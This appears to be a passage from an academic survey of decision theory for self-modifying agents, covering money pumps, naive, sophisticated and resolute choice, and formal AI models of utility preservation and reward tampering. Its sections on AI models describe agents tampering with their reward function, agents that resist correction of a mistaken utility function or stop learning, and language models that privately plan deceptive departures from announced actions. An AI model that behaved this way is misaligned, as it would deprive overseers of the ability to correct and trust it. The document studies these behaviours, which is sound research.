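Gustafsson uses the series of three returning offers to show how much depends on this. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first offer, it would foolishly refuse the other two and stay at C, and that if it refused the first, it would accept the other two and end at B. It prefers B to C, so it ought to refuse the first offer. Accepting would then be irrational, so the foolish refusals would only follow an irrational move. These expectations are consistent, and an agent that holds them avoids paying to get A back, though it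 still ends at a design it likes less than A.

Gustafsson's answer is to use "BI-terminating" trees, in which every move that backward induction (BI) prescribes ends the series. Tree 2 is BI-terminating because the prescribed move is always to accept, and any acceptance ends the offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed its structure to have this property because the pump with returning offers lacks it.

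In Tree 2, one can show that the agent should pay for the seal without assuming anything about how it would behave after a mistake:

- Suppose it could reach all three offers without an irrational move. It would then trust itself to take C at the last one. Refusing B would therefore mean getting C, which it likes less than B, so refusing B would be irrational. But it has to refuse B to reach the last offer, which contradicts the supposition.
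- Suppose it could reach the offer of B without an irrational move. It would then trust itself to accept B, since refusing would be irrational. Refusing the seal would therefore mean getting B, which it likes less than A minus. Refusing the seal would be irrational too, which is again a contradiction.

This leaves the first offer as the only point the agent can reach by rational moves, and the agent has to accept that offer. The proof assumes only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to be rational, at points it can reach by rational moves.

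This argument also bears on self-regulation, a rule that some philosophers offer in defence of cyclic preferences. Under this rule, an agent must avoid, where it can, any option from which rational later choices might lead to an ending it wouldn't pick if it chose among all the endings at once. In Tree 2 the agent wouldn't pick A minus in such a choice, so it must refuse the seal. It then ends at B or C, which saves the fee but loses design A. Gustafsson replies that refusing the seal is still irrational by the proof above. He also constructs a tree with chance events in which the agent can't satisfy the rule, because both of its initial options lead to prospects it wouldn't have picked. The agent then takes the better of the two and pays.

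Rabinowicz is less worried about trust, at least for short series. In a series of three offers that ends on refusal, only the last choice point comes after a mistake, and choosing well there requires no further predictions. In somewhat longer series, an agent that starts out confident could treat a few bad moves as isolated slips. This seems reasonable if the agent stays the same throughout, but less so if each step rewrites it, because a bad rewrite is a mistake that might also damage the agent's ability to choose well. Tree 2 avoids this problem too, since only the unchanged agent makes choices in it.

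### Series without a last offer

If the offers never end, backward induction has no last choice to start from, so the even-odd result for the agent with cyclic preferences no longer follows. Suppose again that a refusal ends the series. If the agent expects to refuse the next offer, it should accept the present one. If it expects to accept the next offer and then stop, it should refuse the present one. It could consistently expect to accept every odd-numbered offer and refuse every even-numbered one, or the reverse. Backward induction doesn't settle which, so the agent may either stay at A or move to C.

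Endless series can also cause trouble for agents with coherent preferences. In Gustafsson's example, an exploiter keeps offering the agent more money, and the agent can leave with its winnings at any point by refusing the next offer. Each acceptance looks like an improvement, but if the agent accepts every offer, it has to give everything back and pay a little extra. An agent that could always make one more improvement to itself before starting work would be in a similar position.

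Some critics conclude that money-pump arguments prove too much, since they seem to condemn even faultless preferences. Gustafsson answers with another proof by contradiction, which shows that the agent isn't rationally required to accept every offer. If it were, it would foresee at the first offer that it would pay extra by accepting and lose nothing by refusing, so accepting would be irrational. To show that accepting every offer isn't even rationally permitted, he needs a more cautious rule, which forbids an option if it might rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative might rationally lead to.

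Neither proof shows when the agent should stop, and Gustafsson only sketches an answer. Any reason for stopping after, say, the fortieth offer would be arbitrary, since nothing distinguishes that offer from the forty-first, and the agent would no longer find the reason convincing when the time came. He therefore thinks the agent should stop at the start and keep what it has. He admits that this means passing up free money. He concludes that giving up a sure gain can't by itself be a sign of irrationality, though paying for something one could have kept for free still can.

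### Trees that the agent doesn't know in full

Backward induction requires a finite decision tree that the agent knows in full. A self-modifying agent will rarely have one, since a more capable successor may find rewrites that the present agent can't describe. Hammond, the economist who devised the example of the addict, considers two versions of this problem. A tree may be too large to analyse to the end, so the agent has to cut it short. It may also gain branches that nobody foresaw, in which case Hammond calls it "enlivened".

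He retells the story of Odysseus (Ulysses) as a sequence of four decision trees. Sailors who know nothing of the sirens see only a short route past an island and a long detour, so they take the short route. Once the sorceress Kirke has warned Odysseus that sailors who hear the song never leave, the detour looks better. She then mentions that he could stop everyone's ears with wax, which makes the short route safe. Finally, she says that his crew could tie him to the mast with his own ears open, so that he hears the song and still gets home. A sophisticated sailor with the same preferences throughout would choose differently in each tree, and each choice would be correct for that tree.

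When an agent has to cut a decision tree short, Hammond proposes that it estimate, at each cut, the value it would have found by working back from the end. Chess programs do something similar when they judge a position by playing out a sample of possible continuations. After each decision, the agent discards the branches it can no longer reach, uses the effort this saves to fill in more of the remaining tree, and decides again.

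The chess player Vladimir Kramnik once failed to make the second of these steps in a game against the program Deep Fritz, when he overlooked that it could checkmate him in one move. He said afterwards that he had been rechecking the same line for several moves. Hammond suggests that Kramnik was so attached to his earlier picture of the game that he didn't revise it when the position changed.

As with unexpected offers, an agent's estimates can allow for unknown branches that it can't describe. A sailor who had noticed that ships taking the short route never came back could have given that route a lower value without knowing about any song. But Hammond's method doesn't establish which estimates are right. He acknowledges that an agent can be perfectly consistent in using estimates it has no good grounds for.

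The method also makes assumptions about preferences that a self-modifying agent may not satisfy. The estimates are expected utilities, so an agent with cyclic preferences can't form them. Hammond lets the agent's utility function expand to cover new outcomes, but keeps its values for the old outcomes fixed. If a rewrite might reverse some of those values, the estimate at a cut must also include a guess at what a successor with different values would do there.

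Unforeseen branches also make locks riskier. The starting agent in the graded example bought a lock to prevent two further steps it knew about. If a rewrite it would have valued at 8 had become available after the first step, the lock might have blocked that too.

### Does exploitability prove irrationality?

Rabinowicz's pump shows that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money even though it foresees everything. But he doubts that this proves its preferences irrational, because an attitude can be judged by its grounds as well as its effects, and cyclic preferences may have good grounds. In an example he takes from Schumm, someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. For any two boxes, the shades of two colours are too close to tell apart, so the person chooses by the third colour. They prefer the second box to the first for its blue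 ball, the third to the second for its green ball, and the first to the third for its red ball. Each preference is sensible, but together they form a cycle.

Rabinowicz uses an example about beliefs to show that a well-grounded attitude can be exploitable. Suppose someone thinks she may soon be brainwashed into being too sceptical about a claim H. She thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that she will come to give H a probability of ½. On the assumption that this happens, she now gives H a probability of ¾. This violates the Reflection principle, which tells people to defer to their own future probabilities, but deferring to a brainwashed self would hardly be reasonable.

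A bookmaker can still profit from her whether or not she becomes sceptical. He sells her two bets at prices that are fair by her present beliefs. The first costs 1 unit and pays 5 if she becomes sceptical. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a refund if she doesn't become sceptical. If she does become sceptical, he offers to buy back the second bet for 10, which will then seem fair to her. She gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second, for a net loss of 1. If she doesn't become sceptical, she gets her 15 back but loses the 1 unit she paid for the first bet.

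She could refuse the early bets if that would prevent the later offer. But suppose the bookmaker will offer her the same terms on H whatever she does now. She knows that she will accept, and refusing the early bets won't prevent that. If he adds a small reward to each bet, backward induction leads her to take them all. She is as exploitable as the agent with cyclic preferences, although her beliefs are reasonable.

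Rabinowicz admits that the comparison is imperfect. The person in it expects her judgement to get worse, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences expects its preferences to stay the same. Gustafsson replies to Hedden that the stages of an agent in a money pump all want the same thing and ought to be able to coordinate. That reply applies here too, and it is a fairly strong case against the agent in Tree 2, which makes every choice by the same preferences.

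The comparison works better for an agent whose successors have different values. Rabinowicz describes a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. Of three goods, the wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while the husband prefers z to y. A trader can get the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x, charging a fee each time. The couple pay three fees to get back what they had, though neither has cyclic preferences or made a bad choice. A line of successors can lose in the same way if its values change back and forth. The loss would then show that the successors don't act as one agent. Rabinowicz considers acting as one agent over time desirable but not rationally required.

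## How formal models of self-modifying AI treat the future self

AI researchers have built mathematical models of agents that choose their own successors. These models rarely use terms from sequential decision theory, but they include naive and sophisticated agents under other names. Nearly all start with an agent that has a utility function, which limits what we can learn from them about incoherent preferences.

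### Three ways to value a rewrite

In the utility modification model of Everitt and colleagues, each action includes the choice of the utility function that the successor will act on. Their 2016 paper compares three ways for an agent to calculate the value of such an action. All three have the form

$$Q(ha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,\right],$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action, and $h'$ is the history once the environment has responded. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $V^{\pi}(h')$ is the value of continuing under policy $\pi$. The calculations differ in which utility function and which policy the agent puts into the formula.

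| Agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to changing its utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the successor's | its present one | seeks an easier one |
| Ignorant | its own | its present one | indifferent |
| Realistic | its own | the successor's | avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It therefore does best by installing a function that always returns 1, which gives it the maximum total value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The starting agent in the graded example would make the same mistake if it adopted its successor's values. The hedonistic calculation also adds utilities from different functions. Everitt and colleagues make this possible by keeping all utilities between 0 and 1, but the rows of the graded example have no common scale.

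The ignorant agent is close to a naive one. It judges the future by its present utility function, but it assumes that its present policy will make all its later choices, however it modifies itself now. It therefore ignores how a rewrite would change those choices, and may damage itself by accident. It may have an accurate model of what rewrites do but not use it when it calculates values.

The realistic agent is sophisticated because it predicts what its successor will do and judges the result by its current utility function. A realistic version of the chess program would not change its utility function, because a successor whose utility function gave every move the maximum score would have no reason to win.

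### The preservation theorem

The main theorem concerns an agent whose initial policy $\pi_1$ maximises the realistic value. If $\pi_t$ is the policy it has rewritten itself into by time $t$, then

$$Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

for any history $h$ that the agent's own choices could have produced. By the original utility function, the new policy's choice is as good as the original policy's would have been.

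The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy chooses optimally by the original utility function, but one possible successor would choose badly after some response from the environment. The agent gives every response a nonzero probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than one that keeps the original policy, and an agent choosing optimally can't select it. The next policy must therefore also choose optimally, and the same argument applies to every later policy.

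In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard considers an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and let the agent break ties however it likes. Their agent can therefore change its utility function if the new one leads to equally good choices. The theorem guarantees good behaviour by the original standard, which is a slightly weaker guarantee than that the agent will keep its original preferences. It also allows a successor that would behave badly in situations the agent will never reach.

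The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do, and that neither its utility nor the environment's response depends on the rewrite itself. Such an agent can't value a design for its own sake, and nobody can pay it to change. Each agent in the graded example has a coherent ranking, but the example violates the assumption about utility. The starting agent values one step of change at 5 and no change at 0, so it has a reason to modify itself that the theorem rules out.

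Preserving the utility function can also be unwelcome. If the designers gave the agent the wrong function, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning.

### When the reward function changes

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents whose reward function can change while they work. Either a user or the agent may alter this function, which is the program that scores each state of the world.

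In the running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants only diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the mistake, and two other squares let the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, uses those two squares to make both objects valuable and then collects them all.

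One remedy is for the agent to score the predicted future with the reward function it has now. At time $k$ it maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $m$ is the last time step, and $\Theta_k$ stands for the present settings of the reward function. If those settings change, the agent may reverse course, for example by removing rocks that it had earlier pushed into the goal area. The designers still have to decide whether it should take such reversals into account when it plans.

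A "TI-considering" agent, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then, so it has a reason to keep its present one. It is the same as the "realistic" agent of 2016. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions. It therefore predicts the same future whether or not the function is changed, and has no reason to cause or prevent a change. It doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

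The agent here is deliberately designed to be naive so that people can correct it. But a TI-ignoring agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents depends on whether correction or this protection matters more. The training method may determine which type results even if nobody chooses, since some versions of the learning algorithm SARSA may naturally produce TI-considering agents, and Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring ones.

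These results hold only if the reward function has no direct effect on the world and its settings don't themselves earn reward. For the TI-considering agent, the settings must also carry no information about what will happen next. If other agents could read the function, for instance, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

The same paper describes another design that avoids the conflict between present and future selves. The agent pursues the reward function that the user intends, and treats what the user tells it as evidence about that function. This evidence may change its estimate of the function but not its goal, so if it trusts the information, it goes to the user as soon as possible. But the designer has to specify correctly how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants.

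### Small mistakes over many rewrites

The preservation theorem requires the starting agent to choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this requirement by considering an agent that may pick an action worth up to $\epsilon$ less than the best one. It also considers agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or too strong a preference for the near future.

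Only imperfect choice gets worse over repeated self-modification. After $t$ steps, the most that the agent's rewrites can cost it in expected future value is

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The loss can grow exponentially because of discounting. A loss of $\delta$ that begins at time $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. An agent that tolerates errors of up to $\epsilon$ may therefore accept a rewrite that does great harm if the harm comes late enough.

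With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the highest possible value is 100, and the limit on the loss doubles about every 69 steps, reaching 100 after a little over 900. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible value is 10, and the agent could lose all of it after about 66 steps.

The other errors don't compound, because a perfect optimiser never picks a successor that does worse by its own standards. They may still cause large losses from the beginning. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and each moment's utility is wrong by up to 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of 100. If the probabilities the agent assigns to what happens next are wrong by up to 0.01, the upper bound on the loss is about 99.5, and the true worst case is at least half of that.

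These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. The starting agent also never loses more than $\epsilon$ by its own discounted values. The decline matters to someone who cares about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable. Knowing that it makes mistakes wouldn't necessarily help the agent, because its reasoning about them would be just as imperfect.

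A series of rewrites can also damage an agent's ability to learn, even though each rewrite looks acceptable on its own, as with preference drift. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that can enlarge the set of models it learns from. If its utility function rewards a good fit to the existing data and adds a bonus for larger sets, it can approve one enlargement after another. But it is guaranteed to be able to generalise from a finite amount of data, whatever the source, only if the capacity of the sets it can reach has a fixed limit. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to human oversight, since an agent without such a limit might not generalise from a finite number of corrections.

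### What the models assume about preferences

None of these preservation results applies directly to an agent with incoherent preferences. No utility function can represent cyclic preferences, and a single utility function ranks every pair of options, so it can't represent preferences that leave some pairs unranked. Taking an expected value rules out the risk attitudes in Allais' puzzle. Discounting by a constant factor at each step rules out present bias, and Tětek and colleagues note that it keeps preferences consistent over time. Their impatient agent discounts too steeply but never reverses its plans.

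For some incoherent agents, the proof fails and its conclusion is also false. On the first day, Strotz's consumer wants to consume 30 units on the second day, but he can foresee that he will consume 40. If he could modify himself, he would benefit from making his successor weight the last two days equally, so the realistic way of choosing would lead him to change his preferences rather than keep them.

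These models don't include a resolute agent either. Both the TI-considering and the TI-ignoring agent choose afresh at every step, although the TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would not. The 2016 model comes closer, because its policies specify an action for every possible history, and a policy that always selects itself amounts to a plan that the agent keeps. But the theorem covers only agents whose original plan is still optimal, by the original utility function, at every later choice, so they never have to keep to a plan they would otherwise have abandoned.

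Everitt and colleagues also note that, where no self-modification is possible, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action matches the policy. A starting agent could use such a function to make its successor want to follow a plan. This would be precommitment by a sophisticated agent rather than resolute choice, because the successor would only be doing what it wanted.

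### Naive and sophisticated agents in machine learning

Some machine-learning models allow incoherent preferences, though they are built to infer what people value. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who discount a reward at delay $d$ by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets how strongly they discount. With $k=1$ and delays in days, such a person prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, but prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30.

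The value of an action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is what the agent expects to do there. The naive agent predicts $a'$ using the delay $d+1$, as if it would still see things from today's standpoint. The sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0, because the choice will be immediate when it comes. The two models are otherwise identical.

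One example has two agents, Alice and Beth, who prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop but find doughnuts tempting at close range. Alice is naive, so she takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop instead. Beth is sophisticated and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If there were no other route, she would either go straight to a nearer doughnut shop or, if she valued the café enough, walk past the shop, having correctly predicted that she could resist.

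Evans and colleagues then use the model to infer an agent's preferences from its observed routes. In one example, an agent goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, whereas a model without time-inconsistency infers that it prefers doughnuts.

The same behaviour often has several explanations. Beth's detour could also mean that she wanted to eat at a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. The model has no resolute type, so if Alice had resolved to pass the doughnut shop and done so, it would probably have inferred that she had little present bias or liked the café a lot.

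### Do language models have cyclic preferences?

Whether the preservation results could apply to language models depends partly on how coherent the models' preferences are. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), 23 models made forced choices between pairs of possible states of the world. Larger models had fewer cyclic preferences, and a utility function fitted to each one predicted its choices more accurately.

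Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that noise alone does not explain such inconsistencies. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair of items in sets of 50, using jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has a single ranking with random noise, and prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it holds either of those preferences. The models broke this condition more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. A model can break it without a cycle, by preferring A to C too weakly, but some cycles did occur.

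A model may draw on several rankings, each coherent on its own. If it follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. This resembles Rabinowicz's married couple, who can lose money together although neither has cyclic preferences. But these rankings can't all be systems of values, because one model needed nearly five of them to compare city populations, where every question has a correct answer.

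Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse. The model's majority answers fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of choices, but it followed a ranking with at least 90% probability for every pair in only 8. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging each model's answers made four of the five models appear to have a consistent ranking, but that ranking matched none of the individual sets. The study measured the first token of each answer, so the models had no chance to reason before choosing.

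*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in investment choices. Preference cycles were rare, but models often treated identical portfolios differently when their labels or positions changed. If a model's preferences depend this much on how the options are presented, it is hard to say which preferences a self-modification would have to preserve.

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that cycles are unavoidable, because a language model picks the words most likely to follow a text rather than the option with the highest value. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 to "yes" when asked whether A is true, 0.4 when asked about B, and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". If it always gives the likelier answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm that at least one of them is true. Goldstein thinks its choices between actions must go wrong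 similarly. He assumes that the model's probabilities consistently reflect what sentences mean, and he allows that it might stay coherent within a single conversation. A model that faced a series of offers in one conversation might therefore escape a money pump that would work across several conversations.

### Do language models keep to plans?

In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by programming agents to solve software problems, with four language models and eight variations of the plan. Periodic reminders reduced departures from the plan and improved the results. Without an explicit plan, the agents fell back on often incomplete workflows from their training, but they did even worse with a poor plan.

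*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) instead examines plans that agents declare. It measures the share of still-needed steps that an agent completes within its budget, so an agent can drop an obsolete step without penalty. But a high score alone wouldn't show that the agent was resolute, because it might have made the same choices without the plan.

Breaking an announced plan does not show that an agent is naive either. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six repeated games in which they planned privately, announced an action and then acted. When a model departed from its announcement, it was usually carrying out its private plan rather than changing its mind. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of departures were planned before the announcement.

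### Language models that modify themselves

None of these tests of preferences or plans involved self-modification. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it hadn't seen. This is evidence that a model can improve itself in this way, but it doesn't show whether the model's preferences survive.

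Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, comes closer to the question. He let six models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each started with an empty prompt and could draft changes, test them in conversations, adopt them or declare itself finished. In different runs, he gave the models no goal, asked them to make themselves happier, or asked them to make themselves better.

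Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the goal. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in only 1 of 9. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 and it still didn't stop. About 30% of the distinct words in GPT-4o's prompts were new each time, though the prompts stayed about the same length. Claude Opus 4.5 also rejected 71.6% of its drafts, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o.

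Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, even after 100 rounds. This is weak evidence of stability, since Stroganov measured the prompts' wording rather than the models' behavior. The weights also stayed the same throughout, so the same trained model evaluated each change. Modifying the weights could also alter how the model evaluates later changes.

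## Resolute choice: keeping to an adopted plan

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them as given. In Tree 2 it pays for the seal because it foresees that it would otherwise give up design A. Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that an agent could instead rank the available plans at the start and keep to the one it judges best.

Hammond gives the example of a man who would like to try an addictive drug and then stop. If he is naive, he becomes an addict, and if he is sophisticated, he never starts. If he is resolute, he takes the drug and stops as planned, although by then he would rather go on.

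McClennen describes resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves" (quoted in Jaffray 1998, *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*). On this view, the selves don't cooperate in sophisticated choice. Each does the best it can for itself, given what the later ones will do, like separate players in a game. Jaffray gives two reasons to expect the selves of one person to cooperate more than separate players would. They share some interests, and they can't hide their intentions from one another.

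Resolve also differs from physical restraint, which Ulysses used when he had himself tied to the mast. The ropes took away his option of staying with the sirens. A resolute Ulysses would sail untied and go home even though he could stay, and he would avoid the humiliation of being tied up.

### Hammond's argument

Hammond argued in the 1980s that only an agent that conforms to expected utility theory can be sure of carrying out whichever plan it ranks best at the start. McClennen broke this argument down into separate conditions, which Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out roughly as follows:

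- Simple reduction: if one choice at the start settles everything, the agent ranks plans by the prospects they lead to.
- Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence: the agent ranks plans in the same way whether it can settle everything with one choice or has to carry them out step by step.
- Dynamic consistency: at any later point that an acceptable plan reaches, the agent finds acceptable exactly those choices that continue a plan it found acceptable at the start.
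- Separability: at every point, the agent chooses as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no history.

McClennen showed that an agent that meets all four conditions must have complete and transitive preferences that obey Independence. To see why Independence is required, suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a gamble on Y and Z to the same gamble with X in place of Y. It faces a tree in which it gets to choose between X and Y with probability $p$, and otherwise receives Z. The first two conditions make choosing Y its best plan. But if it gets to choose, Z is no longer possible, so separability makes it choose X. It has then abandoned its plan without learning anything it hadn't allowed for, which violates dynamic consistency.

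Cyclic preferences lead to a similar conflict without any chance events. At the start of Tree 2, the Uncovered-Choice Rule permits the plan of refusing all three offers and keeping A. But the agent prefers C to A, so separability requires it to take C at the last offer, and it can't carry out the plan.

An agent with such preferences has to give up at least one condition, and each way of handling a series of choices gives up a different one:

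| Agent | Condition it gives up | Hammond's example |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Dynamic consistency | He plans to stop and then carries on |
| Sophisticated | Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence | He would pick "take it, then stop" if one choice settled everything, but as things are he never starts |
| Resolute | Separability | He stops, although he would carry on if he faced the same choice afresh |

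Hammond's conclusion thus depends on separability. He supports separability with the principle that acts have value only through their consequences, since an outcome that can no longer happen isn't a consequence of anything the agent does now.

### Two ways to reject separability

The economist Mark Machina rejected separability in 1989 by arguing that a risk still counts after it has passed. Let $V$ be the function by which an agent ranks gambles. In the tree with X, Y and Z, a separable agent that gets to choose compares $V(X)$ with $V(Y)$. Machina's agent still compares

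$$V(X, p;\; Z, 1-p) \quad\text{with}\quad V(Y, p;\; Z, 1-p),$$

although Z can no longer happen. It has run the risk of getting Z, and it treats that risk as something it has consumed rather than something irrelevant. It chooses Y for the same reason that it planned to, so it needs no special firmness. McClennen's agent would choose X if it faced the choice afresh, and it chooses Y because that was the plan.

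Lotito considers the two models substantially equivalent, and they give the same answer in this tree. But they seem to give different answers in a series of offers without chance events, where Machina's agent has no past risk to take into account. At the last offer in Tree 2, Machina's agent compares C with A and takes C. An agent whose preferences are cyclic, or change along the way, needs McClennen's version to refuse.

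### What resolve saves

McClennen's case for resolute choice is pragmatic. As Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen accepts a principle as a requirement of rationality only if an agent that violates it pursues its objectives less effectively. A resolute agent violates separability and does better than a sophisticated one, so McClennen concludes that rationality doesn't require separability.

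The examples support his view, at least from the standpoint of the starting agent. In Tree 2, a resolute agent can keep design A without paying for the seal by adopting and following a plan to refuse all three offers. The first two refusals are easy, because it prefers A to both A minus and B. It needs resolve only at the last offer, where it prefers C. In Tree 1, it can keep A by refusing the first offer, which ends the series. A sophisticated agent ends with C in Tree 1 and pays to keep A in Tree 2.

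In the graded example, the starting agent most wants to take one step and stop, which it values at 5. If it is sophisticated, it either takes no steps and gets 0 or buys the lock and gets 4. If it is resolute, it gets the full 5, provided its successor stops as planned even though the successor would prefer to end after two steps. The starting agent is not stable, since it deliberately changes its values by one step, but its successor is stable.

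McClennen claims only that an agent can keep to some plans. According to Lotito, he thinks resolve is feasible where both the earlier and the later self would lose by not cooperating. The graded example seems to meet this condition. Without cooperation, the series ends with no steps, which the starting agent values at 0 and the agent after one step values at 1. Both value one step at 5.

By the time the successor has to do its part, however, it can't go back to zero steps. It can stop and get 5, or continue and, as it can foresee, end up with 6. It has already received all the benefit of the arrangement, so it has a reason to stop only if a past benefit can provide one. Someone who accepts separability will deny that it can.

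Resolute choice may be poorly suited to changing preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it departs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that Ulysses doesn't meet, because his attitudes change. Defenders of resolute choice have mostly had in mind agents with fixed preferences that violate Independence, as in Allais' puzzle. Such an agent's later self has the same preferences as the earlier one, but the successor in the graded example has different values, so the figure of 5 also depends on assuming that the successor treats its predecessor's plan as binding.

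### Choosing against a preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory also contains a more basic objection, that choosing against one's preferences to fulfil an earlier plan would seem to "defy the very notion of preference".

If an agent cares about honouring its commitments, a full description of the outcomes should include whether it has honoured them. At the last offer in Tree 2, the agent would then be choosing between C with the plan broken and A with the plan kept. If it preferred A with the plan kept, it would refuse C because it wanted to, and a sophisticated agent with the same preferences would refuse it too. If the agent doesn't care about commitments and refuses C anyway, it is choosing what it judges to be worse, all things considered.

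The entry suggests that defenders of resolute choice may be reading decision trees differently, so that the agent is not really free to follow its preferences at the later "choice points". Adopting a plan would then bind the agent's later choices without any loss to the agent. This would help a self-modifying agent, but it assumes that the agent already has a way of binding its successors.

McClennen distinguishes how an agent evaluates its remaining options partway through a plan from how it would evaluate the same options in a fresh problem, and he can reply that the objection confuses the two. A resolute agent at the last offer would pick C in a fresh problem, but partway through its plan it finds only refusal acceptable. Refusing is therefore consistent with how it evaluates its options at that point.

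This makes resolute choice intelligible, but it doesn't explain why adopting a plan should give an agent a reason to refuse something it would otherwise take. The pragmatic case explains why it is good to be an agent that keeps its plans. In Tree 2, such an agent benefits by refusing the seal, which saves it the fee, but it has already saved the fee when it is offered C. Gustafsson's objections, which concern what exactly a resolution changes in the agent, raise the same problem.

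### Which plan to adopt

Even if an agent can keep to any plan it adopts, it still has to adopt one. McClennen requires that any finite set of plans include at least one that the agent doesn't rank below any other. An agent with cyclic preferences seems to fail this requirement, so it has no best plan to keep to.

The Uncovered-Choice Rule only partly fills the gap. It rules out paying for A but permits A, B and C. In Tree 2, an agent that plans to become C refuses the seal, refuses B even though it prefers B to C, and then accepts C permanently. It loses design A despite being perfectly resolute. In Tree 1, a resolute agent that plans to become B accepts two offers and then refuses A minus, even though it prefers A minus to B. Resolute choice therefore prevents exploitation in both trees, because no permitted plan includes paying the fee, but whether the agent stays as it is depends on which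 plan it happens to pick.

McClennen's formal condition of dynamic consistency is looser still. It requires that each later choice continue some plan that was acceptable at the start, not necessarily the plan the agent started with. An agent could refuse the seal to keep A and then accept B at the next offer without violating the condition. To rule this out, we have to add that the agent picks a single plan and stays with it.

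One might hope to select a plan by McClennen's test of feasibility, under which cooperation has to leave every self better off than sophisticated choice would. The results are awkward for an agent that wants to stay as it is:

| | Sophisticated ending | Endings the agent prefers to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | C | B |
| Tree 2 | A minus | A and C |

In Tree 1, keeping A isn't an improvement by this test, because the agent prefers C to A. In Tree 2, keeping A is an improvement, but so is becoming C, and the agent prefers C if it compares just those two. Taken this way, the test doesn't favour A in either tree.

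Lotito finds a related gap in games between two players who move in turn and want different things. In some of these games, one outcome is better for both players than the one sophisticated choice leads to, and a resolute pair can aim for it. In others, two outcomes are better for both, and the players can't choose between them just by aiming to do better than sophisticated choice. She suggests that they would have to bargain.

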